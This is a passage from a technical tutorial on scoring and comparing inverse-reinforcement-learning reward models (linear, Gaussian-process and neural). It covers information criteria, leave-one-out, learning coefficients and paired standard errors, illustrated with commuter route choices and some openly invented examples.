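The same paper measured the difference in a simulation of best-subset selection, which searches for the best unpenalised fit with a limited number of features. The procedure used about 9 degrees of freedom to select slightly fewer than 3 non-zero weights on average. Analysts in applied work often use an L1 penalty to pick features, refit the selected features without the penalty and report AIC with the number of selected features as k. This undercounts the degrees of freedom, because refitting removes the shrinkage that justified the simple count.

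Several other conditions apply:

- **Redundant features.** If minutes on hilly roads, minutes on flat roads and total minutes all survive, they count as two parameters. *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) shows that the rank of the surviving columns is the right estimate. For a reward model, the natural equivalent is the rank of the Fisher information for the surviving weights.
- **Other penalties.** The 2007 proof does not extend to the elastic net, which combines L1 and quadratic penalties, or to SCAD, which shrinks large weights less.
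- **Choice models.** The exact result is for linear regression with normal noise and a fixed λ. Ninomiya and Kawano (2016), in *AIC for the Lasso in generalized linear models*, derive a version for a wider class that includes one-step choices between two roads. Their criterion did about as well as cross-validation, or better, with less computation. *AIC for Non-concave Penalized Likelihood Method* (2015) objects that their large-sample argument does not guarantee that the weights converge to the right values.

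When the analyst uses AIC to choose λ, the number of candidate features also matters. *Efficiency for Regularization Parameter Selection in Penalized Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (2013) proves that AIC is efficient for models such as logistic regression, meaning that in large samples the model it selects predicts about as well as the one with the best available λ. In the paper's simulations, however, AIC tended to choose overly complex models when the largest candidate model was big relative to the sample size.

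BIC also relies on a quadratic approximation, which fails under an L1 penalty because the penalty has a sharp corner at zero, where it puts many of the weights. Posterior draws and leave-one-out avoid this approximation.

### Gaussian-process rewards

A Gaussian process replaces the weighted sum of features with a probability distribution over reward functions. A kernel determines how similar the rewards of two states should be, given their features. Levine and colleagues built an IRL method on this idea in 2011. Apart from a small stabilising term, their kernel is

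k(x, x′) = b × exp(−½ × sum over features j of Λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

where b is the overall variance of the reward and Λⱼ is the relevance weight of feature j. If the weight for scenery is near zero, two roads that differ only in scenery must have nearly the same reward. If it is large, their rewards can differ freely. A low relevance weight does not prove that a feature is unimportant, because a reward that changes slowly and steadily with scenery also gives a low weight.

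The method chooses reward values u at a set of representative states, called inducing points, and the kernel fills in the rest. It searches for the values and kernel settings that maximise

log P(record | reward) − ½uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| + log prior on the kernel settings

up to a constant, where K contains the kernel values for every pair of inducing points. The second term is a quadratic penalty with K⁻¹ in place of λ. Together with the log|K| term, it penalises complicated kernels and so helps to set the relevance weights.

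Levine and colleagues call those two terms, with the constant and the prior, the GP log marginal likelihood. That name fits ordinary regression, where u is observed data. Here u is unknown, and the method maximises over it instead of averaging, so the result is not the marginal likelihood of the behaviour and should not be used in its place to compare feature sets. Levine and colleagues add a prior because the objective would otherwise go to infinity as b and u shrink to zero together.

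Levine and colleagues tested their Gaussian-process method on a 32-by-32 grid where the reward depended non-linearly on distances to coloured objects. With 16 or more example paths, the learned reward led to policies as good as those from the true reward. The method also did better than linear methods on human demonstrations in a driving simulator. They deliberately chose tasks that were hard for linear methods, so these results do not show that a Gaussian process would improve on a linear reward for the commuters.

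### The effective count of a kernel

If W is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the reward values, the effective count is

trace[(W + K⁻¹)⁻¹W]

This is the earlier trace with K⁻¹ as the penalty matrix. Suppose two roads differ only by one unit of scenery. Each appears at its own junction against an alternative with a known reward, and about 45 decisions at each junction give each road's unknown reward a curvature of 10. With b = 1, the parameter count depends on the relevance weight for scenery as follows.

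| Relevance weight | Correlation between the two rewards | Effective count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.44 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Every row has two unknown rewards, but they behave like a single parameter when scenery is irrelevant. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the same effect, where the parameter count falls when many inputs are nearly identical under the kernel. For kernel ridge regression, a related method, *How Many Machines Can We Use in Parallel Computing* (2018) shows that the count is roughly the number of kernel eigenvalues above the penalty strength, provided the smaller ones decay fast enough. Like the earlier formula, the trace does not include the flexibility gained by fitting the relevance weights.

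### Why marginal likelihood and leave-one-out can disagree

Let x be the ratio of curvature to penalty in one direction, which was h/λ for linear rewards. If the model is correct and no single decision is too influential, leave-one-out lowers the log score by about x/(1 + x), which never exceeds one. The corresponding term in the marginal likelihood is ½ log(1 + x), which has no upper limit. The marginal likelihood therefore penalises a direction less than leave-one-out does when x is below about 4, and more when the data determine the direction more precisely.

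In this invented comparison, both rewards are Gaussian processes. The first has a few strongly determined directions, and the second has many weak ones.

| | {time, turns} | {time, scenery} |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | 5 with x = 1,000 | 40 with x = 0.25 |
| Log-likelihood at the fitted reward | −222.0 | −225.0 |
| Effective count | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Approximate leave-one-out score | −227.0 | −233.0 |
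| Quadratic penalty | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Sum of ½ log(1 + x) | 17.3 | 4.5 |
| Approximate log marginal likelihood | −241.8 | −233.5 |

{time, turns} leads by 6.0 under leave-one-out, but {time, scenery} leads by 8.3 under the marginal likelihood. The {time, turns} reward predicts better once fitted to the record, but its prior was much vaguer about the choices commuters would make.

### Choosing the number of utility functions

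*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) applies leave-one-out to a related problem, in which people can pick several options from a set. Someone looking at laptops, for example, may be unable to choose between a fast one and a light one. The model assigns each option d hidden utilities, each with its own Gaussian process. Errors aside, a person rejects an option only if another beats it on every utility.

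Benavoli and colleagues rule out AIC and BIC for choosing d, the number of utilities, because the number of parameters grows with the data. Instead, they fit the model with d = 1, compute the PSIS-LOO score, and add one utility at a time until the score stops improving. They first tested this procedure on four artificial datasets with two true utilities, and the score was best at d = 2 in all four. Each unnecessary utility lowered the score by between 8 and 18 and, by their count, added 50 or 150 parameters, so a penalty of one per parameter would have been far too large.

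They then used five regression datasets, each with three measured outputs. For example, the additive manufacturing dataset (AM) records the roughness, strength and elongation of printed parts. They treated the three outputs as true utilities and used them to generate choices between pairs of objects. The PSIS-LOO scores from one of the five repetitions are given below (higher is better).

| Dataset | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
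|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | −16,335 | −186 | −152 | −160 | −170 |
| EDM | −5,646 | −138 | −136 | −158 | −173 |
| Jura | −11,182 | −254 | −194 | −207 | −223 |
| Slump | −10,754 | −211 | −179 | −199 | −234 |
| Vehicle | −12,692 | −272 | −174 | −179 | −205 |

The procedure selected d = 3 in every dataset and repetition. The large improvement from one utility to two is less informative than it looks, because with one utility the likelihood formula assigns zero probability to keeping both options. The true log score is therefore minus infinity whenever someone keeps both, and the finite scores for d = 1 presumably come from rounding or a lower limit in the software.

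Three utilities score better than two by 32 to 98 in four datasets, but by only 2 in EDM. Stan's *loo glossary* treats differences below 4 as small, so the EDM score does not clearly favour either, although the selection of three in all five repetitions gives it some further support. Benavoli and colleagues report no standard errors or Pareto k values for these scores. They also draw from a variational approximation, a simpler distribution that stands in for the posterior, and compute importance ratios as if the draws came from the posterior itself. Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, warns that some approximations of this kind overfit more than accurate integration does.

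The choices come from measured outputs rather than from people, so the study shows that the procedure can recover a known number of utilities under favourable conditions. Applying it to reward features would also require a much larger search. Choosing among five values of d takes at most five fits, whereas a full forward search through 20 features takes 210. Vehtari notes that selecting among many candidates can itself overfit, because the winner is chosen partly for a score that happened to be too high.

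### When p_loo exceeds the number of parameters

The analytic count, p_waic and p_loo should be close when the model is correct, the penalty is fixed and no unit has much influence. The analytic count needs only one fit, but it assumes that the score varies as the model predicts, so it can never exceed the nominal count. Both p_waic and p_loo reflect how the score varies in the actual record and can exceed the nominal count. If people differ so much that the score variance is twice the curvature, the person-level p_waic for the four-weight reward would be about 4.98 instead of 2.49, which is more than its four nominal parameters even though the penalty shrinks two of them substantially.

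Vehtari and colleagues advise against overinterpreting p_waic, which can be far too low when the prior is weak. Because p_loo is only as reliable as the leave-one-out estimate used to compute it, the first step with a surprising value is to check the Pareto k values.

According to Stan's glossary, a p_loo above the total number of parameters, or above the number of observations, indicates very weak predictive ability and possibly a severely misspecified model. However, in the forum thread *Estimated p_loo > p*, Vehtari tells a user whose model has about 41 parameters not to worry about a p_loo slightly above that number, and suggests that one more than the number of parameters is a more sensible threshold. For a Gaussian process, the total number of parameters includes every unknown reward value, so a p_loo of 8 is not excessive just because the reward depends on two features.

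High k values can also occur when p_loo is below the parameter count. If the model has more than about one parameter for every five observations, the glossary attributes this to a very flexible model or a weak prior, and gives Gaussian processes with short correlation lengths as an example. A left-out unit can be hard to predict with such a model even if the model is correct. If p_loo is far below the parameter count and the model is not this flexible, misspecification is more likely.

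When p_loo is far too high, simulating new records from the fitted model often helps to find the cause. For the commuters, the analyst could compare how much the number of scenic trips varies between people in the simulated and real records. If the real variation is much larger, the model probably needs person-specific weights. According to the glossary, such checks may miss the problem when records are small and rewards are flexible, because the model can reproduce the data it was fitted to. The leave-one-out score already includes the p_loo penalty, so subtracting p_loo from it would not help.

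## Scoring neural reward models

A neural reward replaces the weighted sum of features with a network of hidden units. Each unit forms its own weighted sum of the features, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a curved function. The reward is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Such a network can learn, for instance, that hills matter only in heavy traffic, without the analyst specifying this. The log-likelihood and elpd keep their earlier definitions, but the number of weights is no longer a usable measure of flexibility.

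### 4,401 weights and 400 decisions

A network with 20 input features, 200 hidden units and one output has 4,401 parameters: 4,000 weights into the hidden units, 200 biases, 200 output weights and one output bias. For the commuters' 400 decisions, AIC would add a penalty of 8,802 points and BIC about 26,400. If every decision is between two roads, coin tossing has a −2 log-likelihood of 555, so a network that predicted every decision with certainty would gain only 555 points and would still score worse than coin tossing on both criteria, whatever the commuters did.

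The problem remains when comparing two networks with different features. Each input feature brings 200 weights, which add 1,198 points to BIC. No feature can improve the fit by more than 555 points, so dropping another feature would always improve BIC.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, trained several reward networks of this size on data from 300 people playing a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Players could use an onion for their own soup or leave it for another player. Each network had 18 inputs and 200 hidden units, which makes 4,001 parameters if both layers have biases.

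Many of those parameters are redundant. Four of the inputs mark the direction the player is facing, and exactly one of them is 1 at any time, so raising a hidden unit's weights on all four and lowering its bias by the same amount changes nothing. Six more inputs give the player's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove. Within one kitchen these objects don't move, so the three positions differ only by constants and four of the six inputs are redundant. With 200 hidden units, the five redundant inputs add 1,000 parameters without changing which predictions the network can make in that kitchen. But Oliveira and colleagues also applied the learned rewards to six new layouts, where predictions could depend partly on weights that the recorded play had not determined.

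Counting identifiable parameters with the Fisher information helps only up to a point. With two roads per decision, each decision adds at most one independent direction, so 400 decisions give a rank of at most 400 and leave more than 4,000 zero eigenvalues. BIC's derivation requires full rank, so it fails here. The rank can also change from one set of weights to another. Suppose one hidden unit contributes

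v × tanh(u × scenery)

to the reward, where tanh is an S-shaped curve through zero. If commuters don't care about scenery, the best fit has v = 0 or u = 0. When v is zero, u can take any value without changing a prediction, and the reverse also holds. At the point where both are zero, the log-likelihood is flat to second order in every direction.

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information has full rank everywhere, and singular otherwise. Neural networks are singular, as are many other models with layers or hidden variables.

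Analysts often stop training a network early to prevent overfitting, and Oliveira and colleagues also used weight decay, which acts as a quadratic penalty. Both generally keep training from reaching the maximum log-likelihood, which AIC's derivation assumes. The derivation therefore fails even with the right parameter count, as it does for other penalised rewards.

### The learning coefficient

BIC's penalty reflects how little prior probability falls on weights that predict the data nearly as well as the best weights do. The same reasoning applies to singular models, but this probability shrinks at a different rate as the amount of data grows.

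Let the loss be the expected value of −log P for one decision. Over n decisions, a loss 1/n above the minimum lowers the total log-likelihood by about 1. The table compares a regular model with the scenery unit described above, ignoring constant factors in the loss. Both have two weights with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and n is 400.

| Loss above the minimum | Share of the prior within 1/400 | Penalty on the −2 scale |
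|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 0.2% | 12.5 |
| u²v² | 20% | 3.2 |

BIC would add 12.0 in both cases. That is about right for the regular model but far too much for the singular one, because the singular model's good weights fill a cross-shaped region instead of a small disc.

Watanabe's singular learning theory describes this shrinkage for a broad class of models. When the tolerance ε is small, the share of the prior within ε of the minimum loss is roughly proportional to

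ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which Watanabe also calls the real log canonical threshold, and m is a whole number called its multiplicity. Setting ε to 1/n gives

log marginal likelihood ≈ log L(θ₀) − λ log n + (m − 1) log log n

where θ₀ is a set of weights with the lowest expected loss. In a regular model λ is k/2 and m is 1, which gives BIC's penalty. In the scenery example λ is ½ and m is 2. Watanabe also works through a three-weight neural network with λ = ¾, half the value of 1½ that BIC assumes.

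The learning coefficient λ depends on the truth as well as on the model. If commuters care about scenery, and the record contains several levels of it, both weights of the scenery unit matter and λ rises from ½ to 1. The analyst does not know the truth, so cannot look λ up. Exact values are also rare. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists earlier results for mixture models, small perceptrons, deep linear networks and a few other families. Its own method covers loss functions that are polynomials in two parameters, while a reward network has thousands of parameters.

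The theory also has conditions that reward models may not meet. Units must be independent draws from one distribution, and the log-likelihood must be analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it around every point. Networks with ReLU activations, which have a sharp corner at zero, don't meet the second condition. Watanabe adds a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio that generally fails when a model is both singular and wrong. Since soft-optimal models of people are almost always wrong, it is better to treat λ as an approximate guide than as an exact penalty.

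### WBIC

WBIC estimates the marginal likelihood without requiring λ. The analyst samples from a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power below one:

flattened posterior ∝ prior × L(θ)^β, with β = 1/log n

WBIC = average of −log L(θ) over draws from the flattened posterior

With 400 decisions, β is 0.167, so each decision counts for about a sixth of its usual weight.

This amount of flattening gives the average the right penalty. In a regular model with a weak prior, each weight lowers the average log-likelihood by 1/(2β), which is ½ log n. For set A (time and turns), this gives a WBIC of 230.0 + 2 × 3.0 = 236.0, half its BIC of 472.0. In a singular model, the total reduction is approximately λ log n. Watanabe proves that in both cases WBIC has the same leading terms as the negative log marginal likelihood. WBIC needs only one sampling run for each feature set.

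*Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) tested the approximation on regular and singular models. It generally performed adequately with informative priors, but it could systematically overestimate the evidence for a model, particularly when samples were small. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) gives an expansion whose remainder stays bounded but need not shrink as n grows. A difference of one or two units between feature sets is therefore too small to rely on. For a network, the sampler would also have to visit every important region of a space with thousands of dimensions.

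### Sampling near the trained weights

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, avoid searching the whole space. The local learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of good weights shrinks in a neighbourhood of one solution, w*, such as the weights that training found. Their estimator is

λ̂ = β × average of [log L(w*) − log L(w)], with β = 1/log n

where the draws w come from a flattened posterior that a normal prior holds near w*. If small changes to the weights barely affect the fit, λ̂ is low.

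The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Estimate the gradient of the log-likelihood from a random batch of data and take a small step along it.
3. In the same step, pull the weights slightly back towards w* and add random noise.
4. Repeat thousands of times and discard the early steps.
5. Average the drop in log-likelihood over the remaining steps and multiply by β.

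In this invented example, both networks have 200 hidden units but only one uses scenery.

| Network | log L at trained weights | Average log L while sampling | λ̂ | −2 log L + 2λ̂ log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With scenery | −200 | −290 | 15 | 580 |
| Without scenery | −206 | −284 | 13 | 568 |

A λ̂ of 15 gives the same penalty as a regular model with 30 parameters, far below the nominal count of more than 4,000. The network without scenery leads by 12 points, but if the estimate for the first network were 10% too high, correcting it would lower that network's score by about 16 points and reverse the ranking.

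Sampling can take a long time. For small transformers, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses eight chains of 4,000 steps, discards the first 2,500 steps of each chain, and reports about one hour on a TPU per training run. For a reward network, each step also requires solving the planning problem. At 0.05 seconds per solution, the 32,000 steps in eight such chains would add about 27 minutes. Small batches of decisions save little of this time if all trips share a destination.

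### Tests of accuracy

Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions. These networks make the same predictions as an ordinary linear model, but their redundant weights make them singular. The estimates were close to the theoretical values in networks with up to 100 million parameters, even when sampling started from weights found by training.

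Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that this test compared randomly generated solutions against the lowest possible coefficient, which is only a lower bound for any particular solution. They built solutions whose coefficients they could calculate exactly and used them to test five samplers. Their largest networks again had about 100 million parameters, but for less degenerate solutions they could calculate the coefficient exactly only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

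All five samplers gave accurate averages at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. Two adaptive versions, which rescale each weight's step using recent gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions correctly more often.

SGLD's estimates were too low at the most degenerate solutions but accurate at less degenerate ones, where the adaptive samplers' estimates were consistently too high. These errors may not cancel in a comparison of feature sets, because a network with irrelevant inputs may settle at a more degenerate solution than one without them.

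Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested a small language model, whose true coefficients are unknown. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, an adaptive method, failed visibly by returning invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates. No convergence theorem yet covers this use of either sampler. Existing guarantees assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks exceed those limits.

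The choice of temperature can also change the answer. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers often replace the inverse temperature β = 1/log n with a value at which SGLD behaves better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* sets n × β to 30, whereas β = 1/log n would give 67 for 400 decisions. Every candidate feature set should therefore get the same temperature, step size and pull towards the trained weights.

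Small errors in the starting loss can also cause large errors in λ̂. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) studies this problem with the losses u² and u²v², which both have a true λ of ½. Its simulations add a hidden constant and random noise to the loss, with n × β set to 10,000. At that setting, an error of 0.0001 in the starting loss shifts λ̂ by 1, twice the true value. Incomplete training has a similar effect, and λ̂ can even be negative if the sampler finds better weights than the starting ones.

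The analyst can test the whole procedure on a linear reward before using it on a network. With a weak pull towards the fitted weights, the estimator should return about 1 for set A and 2.5 for set B, which adds hills, traffic lights and scenery. If it returns other values, its settings are wrong for this planner and record.

### One-step leave-one-out

WBIC and the local learning coefficient concern the marginal likelihood. An analyst who wants to predict new decisions needs to estimate elpd instead, and can do so by approximating leave-one-out from a single fit, without drawing any samples.

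Let θ̂ be the fitted weights, gᵢ the gradient of log p(yᵢ|θ) at θ̂, and H the curvature of the negative log-likelihood plus any penalty. At a completed fit, the gradients of all the units and the penalty add up to zero. Removing unit i leaves a slope of −gᵢ, so the peak moves by approximately H⁻¹ times that slope:

θ̂ without i ≈ θ̂ − H⁻¹gᵢ

The log probability of unit i falls by about gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ as a result, which gives

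elpd_loo ≈ log L(θ̂) − sum over units of gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

The influence function of unit i, H⁻¹gᵢ, is the rate at which the fitted weights change as that unit counts for more. The infinitesimal jackknife extrapolates from this rate to estimate the weights with unit i removed completely. Replacing H with the curvature computed without unit i gives a full Newton step, which is usually more accurate for influential units.

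Without a penalty, the sum equals Takeuchi's trace, so the one-step score is TIC divided by −2. To leave out people instead of decisions, the analyst adds up each person's gradients before applying the formula.

Magnusson and colleagues use almost the same correction as a fast substitute for WAIC, with the posterior covariance in place of H⁻¹. For 400 decisions and 4,401 weights, their cost formulas imply computation on the order of:

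- 1.8 million operations with only the variances of the weights
- 7.7 billion with the full covariance matrix
- 34 trillion with second derivatives as well

A modern computer can easily handle the middle option, whose covariance matrix has 19 million entries and takes up about 155 megabytes. The first option ignores correlations between weights, which are strong in a network with redundant parameters.

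These figures assume that the derivatives are already available. In an ordinary classifier, each prediction depends only on its own inputs. In a soft-optimal model, log P(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and both terms depend on the rewards of every road the commuter might take later. Differentiating the planning equations gives

∇Q(s,a) = ∇r(s,a) + γ × (expected ∇V at the next state)

∇V(s) = sum over actions of P(a|s) × ∇Q(s,a)

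where ∇ lists the derivatives with respect to all the weights. The analyst has to solve a second planning problem with 4,401 numbers at each junction in place of one. On a map with 1,000 junctions, V alone requires 4.4 million derivatives. Exact second derivatives would add 9.7 million distinct pairs of weights per junction. The Fisher information is a cheaper substitute for the curvature, since it needs only first derivatives and is never negative in any direction.

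Some programs do not solve for Q and V. Oliveira and colleagues, for example, trained a new policy with an approximate reinforcement-learning algorithm each time they updated the reward. The one-step formula is hard to use in that setting because the log-likelihood is approximate and its derivatives are unreliable.

Early stopping also breaks the formula, because the total gradient is no longer zero. The analyst can check for this by calculating the step given by H⁻¹ times the total gradient. If that step is not much smaller than the steps for single units, training has not gone far enough. Large steps for single units are also a warning, because a parabola may describe the log-likelihood poorly that far from the fit.

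### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, with covariance H⁻¹. The analyst can draw from it and compute leave-one-out scores as before, but the importance ratios need a correction because the draws do not come from the true posterior. Magnusson and colleagues give the ratio as

p(θ|y) / [q(θ) × p(yᵢ|θ)]

where q is the density of the approximation. The Pareto k then reflects errors in the approximation as well as the influence of unit i.

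The version that needs the least computation covers only the last layer. It freezes the hidden units and treats their outputs as 200 fixed features of a linear reward. This leaves 201 parameters and a covariance matrix of about 40,000 entries.

This version is poorly suited to comparing feature sets because its score will tend to favour the larger set. The candidate features enter through the first layer, which was trained on every decision, including those treated as left out. A network with ten useless inputs has 2,000 extra weights that can fit chance patterns, and the approximation assigns no uncertainty to any of them. Last-layer scores can still help to compare penalties on the output weights when the hidden layer was trained on other data.

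A Laplace approximation of the full network includes the first layer but handles flat directions badly. In those directions, only the penalty limits the spread of the draws, so they may land far from the trained weights w*, where the quadratic approximation no longer matches the true log-likelihood. One sign of this is that the average log-likelihood across draws falls below its value at w* by much more than the effective number of parameters would suggest. Linearizing the network around w* often gives more stable predictions, but the result then describes the linear approximation, not the original network.

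Magnusson and colleagues prove that their estimates converge for approximations that become exact with enough data. They give Laplace approximations of regular models as an example, which does not include singular networks.

### Draws from a Bayesian network

Sampling all the weights avoids the normal approximation but takes much more computation. *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) compares Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with mean-field variational inference on an artificial curve-fitting task, using networks of 20 to 2,000 hidden units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to move through the posterior. Mean-field variational inference searches for the best approximation among normal distributions with independent weights. For a network with 20 ReLU units, one Monte Carlo run took as long as 35 variational fits.

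Planning makes Monte Carlo sampling slow for a reward network. If each draw takes 100 gradient steps and each step needs one planning solution that takes 0.05 seconds, 3,000 draws take more than four hours, not counting the extra time to compute the gradients.

Sheinkman and Wade trained the networks on one part of the curve and measured prediction error on another. Within each inference method, networks with higher PSIS-LOO scores tended to have lower errors. This is encouraging, but fitting an artificial curve with one input is much easier than fitting a reward with many features.

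Some of Sheinkman and Wade's models produced Pareto warnings. They computed WAIC as a check, found nearly the same pattern, and concluded that the scores were relatively reliable. The check is weaker than it looks because both scores use the same draws, and the influential observations that make PSIS unreliable do the same to WAIC. Refitting without the flagged observations would be a better test.

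The two inference methods produced scores on different scales, and variational scores were generally lower, especially for wide networks. An analyst who used Monte Carlo for one feature set and variational inference for another would be comparing the methods as well as the features.

A variational fit can also fail without an obvious warning. With 1,000 or more sigmoid units (another S-shaped function), the variational predictions were the same as those of the prior. Two feature sets fitted this way could look equally good because the data had not changed either model's predictions. Comparing the fitted predictions with the prior's would reveal the problem.

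Different starting points can also lead to different solutions. Sheinkman and Wade improved the variational predictions of a 20-unit network by combining ten random starts. Before ranking feature sets, the analyst should repeat each fit from several starts and check whether the scores vary between starts by more than the gap between the sets.

### Refitting in folds

K-fold cross-validation needs no curvature matrix, posterior or parameter count, and it scores the network that training produces, including the effects of early stopping. It is usually the safest choice when refitting the network K times is feasible.

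Training in each fold must start from fresh random weights. Starting from the network trained on all the data would save time, but that network's weights already carry information about the held-out decisions. The analyst also has to choose each fold's stopping point, penalty strength and other settings using only that fold's training data. If the held-out decisions determine when training stops, the score will be too optimistic.

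If one network takes two hours to train, comparing two feature sets with ten folds and three random starts takes 60 fits, or 120 hours on one machine. The fits are independent, so several machines can share the work. If three starts with the same features give total scores of −229, −224 and −233, a lead of 3 for another feature set is weak evidence that it is better. Averaging the predicted probabilities over starts reduces this noise, but the score is then for the averaged model, not for a single network.

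Oliveira and colleagues chose their inputs using heuristics and training results, and judged each reward by the squared error between human trajectories and those of the learned policy. They could test whether a smaller feature set predicts new players equally well by holding out whole players, refitting each network on the rest, and using it to score the held-out players' recorded actions.

### Reward models trained on preferences

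Some reward models learn from comparisons instead of trajectories. People see two options, such as two routes or two answers from a chatbot, and pick the better one. The usual likelihood is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

A reward difference of 0.7 gives a probability of 0.67, the same as in the invented junction example. The model scores each complete option directly, so it needs no planner, and an ordinary training program can compute the derivatives with one backward pass per option.

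Only differences between rewards affect this likelihood, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. For chatbot answers, any part of the reward that depends only on the question also cancels. So a feature such as question length can affect predictions only if it interacts with some property of the answers.

When only the last layer varies, the Newton step has a simple form. Let p be the fitted probability of the recorded choice, and d the hidden-unit outputs for the chosen option minus those for the rejected one. Define c = dᵀH⁻¹d, which is large when few other comparisons resemble this one. Removing the comparison lowers the reward difference by

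(1 − p) × c / [1 − p(1 − p) × c]

The infinitesimal jackknife omits the division. The first-order score also approximates the change in log probability as linear. The table shows all three for one expected choice and one surprising choice, each with c = 2.

| | Expected choice | Surprising choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted probability | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Log score in the full fit | −0.11 | −1.61 |
| First-order score | −0.13 | −2.89 |
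| Infinitesimal jackknife | −0.13 | −3.04 |
| Newton step | −0.13 | −3.76 |

The three agree for the expected choice but differ by up to 0.87 for the surprising one. When the gap is this large, the analyst should refit without that comparison. Calculating all three takes almost no extra time once H is available. But the earlier objection to last-layer scores still applies if the hidden layer was trained on the same comparisons.

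The unit of observation must be chosen as carefully here as for trips. If one person ranks four answers to a question, the ranking produces six pairs. If only the pair A over C is left out, the remaining pairs A over B and B over C largely reveal it, so leave-one-out by pair will overstate how well a flexible reward predicts. Leaving out all six pairs together tests predictions for a new question. For predictions about new people, the unit is again the person.

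## Comparing feature sets that do not contain one another

Set A is nested in set B, but analysts often have to choose between sets that are not nested. Under one theory, for example, commuters might weigh time and turns, and under another, distance and scenery. AIC and leave-one-out can score both feature sets, and a better score still indicates higher estimated predictive accuracy. However, chance alone can produce a much larger gap in scores between non-nested sets than between nested ones.

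### Why chance gaps grow with the record

A feature set's ideal weights are the ones that would predict best with unlimited data. The gap between two sets' maximised log-likelihoods is the gap at their ideal weights, summed over the recorded decisions, plus a difference due to fitting, which raises each set's log-likelihood by about half a unit per weight.

If the larger of two nested sets adds only useless features, both sets make identical predictions at their ideal weights, so the first part is zero. The second part does not grow with n. If the model is otherwise correct, adding three useless features raises the log-likelihood by more than 3.9 in 5% of large records, whether the record holds 400 decisions or 400,000.

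In the earlier Akaike-weight example, two non-nested sets predicted equally well on average but differed on individual decisions. If these differences are independent with standard deviation σ, the first part of the gap has a standard deviation of σ√n. The table uses the same σ of 0.2 and shows the standard deviation of the AIC gap when neither set has a real advantage.

| Decisions | Nested, three useless features | Non-nested, equally good |
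|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 2.4 | 25 |
| 40,000 | 2.4 | 80 |

A fixed cut-off such as 2 AIC points means little for non-nested sets. Two equally good sets would differ by more than 2 points about 80% of the time with 400 decisions and 98% with 40,000. A real advantage eventually exceeds the noise, because it grows in proportion to the number of decisions, n, while the noise grows only with √n.

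### Ripley's objection to AIC

The statistician Brian Ripley wrote on R-help, a mailing list for R users, that AIC differences are much more precise for nested pairs of models than for some non-nested ones (*Nested AIC*, Ripley 2006). He added that sampling error can make a comparison meaningless unless the difference is large, and that what counts as large grows with n. He had given a similar warning in *logLik.lm()* (Ripley 2003), in a discussion where one user was worried about differences of around 0.06.

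He also made a stronger claim, that Akaike proposed AIC only for nested models. Bolker quotes Ripley's 2004 paper *Selecting amongst large classes of models*, which lists nesting among AIC's "crucial assumptions", but doubts that the Akaike passage cited there supports this. Varadhan (2003) objected that AIC estimates how far a model is from the truth, which does not obviously require nesting. Roa (2006) argued that Akaike's principle concerns the expected log-likelihood of a fitted probability model, whatever its structure. The 2006 discussion opened with a question that cited Burnham and Anderson's standard textbook, *Model selection and multimodel inference* (2002), as explicitly allowing non-nested models.

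The reply is right about what AIC estimates, since AIC's derivation deals with one feature set at a time. But an estimate can be right on average and still too noisy to rank two sets. Ripley is therefore still right about precision, and the analyst needs to estimate the noise.

### The paired procedure

Vehtari and colleagues give a standard error that takes advantage of both sets being scored on the same units:

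1. Compute a leave-one-out score for every unit under both feature sets.
2. Subtract one score from the other for each unit, and call the result dᵢ.
3. Add up the differences to get the total lead.
4. Calculate the standard error:

standard error = √n × (standard deviation of d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

An analyst using AIC can do the same with the log-likelihood of each unit at the fitted weights. The penalties change the total lead but not its standard error.

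Suppose the twenty commuters make 400 decisions at junctions with several exits, and {time, turns} leads {distance, scenery} by 9. If the per-decision differences have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the lead is 0.9 × √400 = 18. The lead is then half a standard error, and an approximate 95% interval runs from −26 to 44. The AIC gap would be about 18 points, which would give {time, turns} an Akaike weight of 0.9999.

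The spread should be measured on the differences between the two sets' scores for each decision. If each set's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, each total has a standard error of 24. Combining these standard errors as if the totals were independent would give 34 for the difference, which is too large because decisions that are hard to predict with one set are usually hard to predict with the other.

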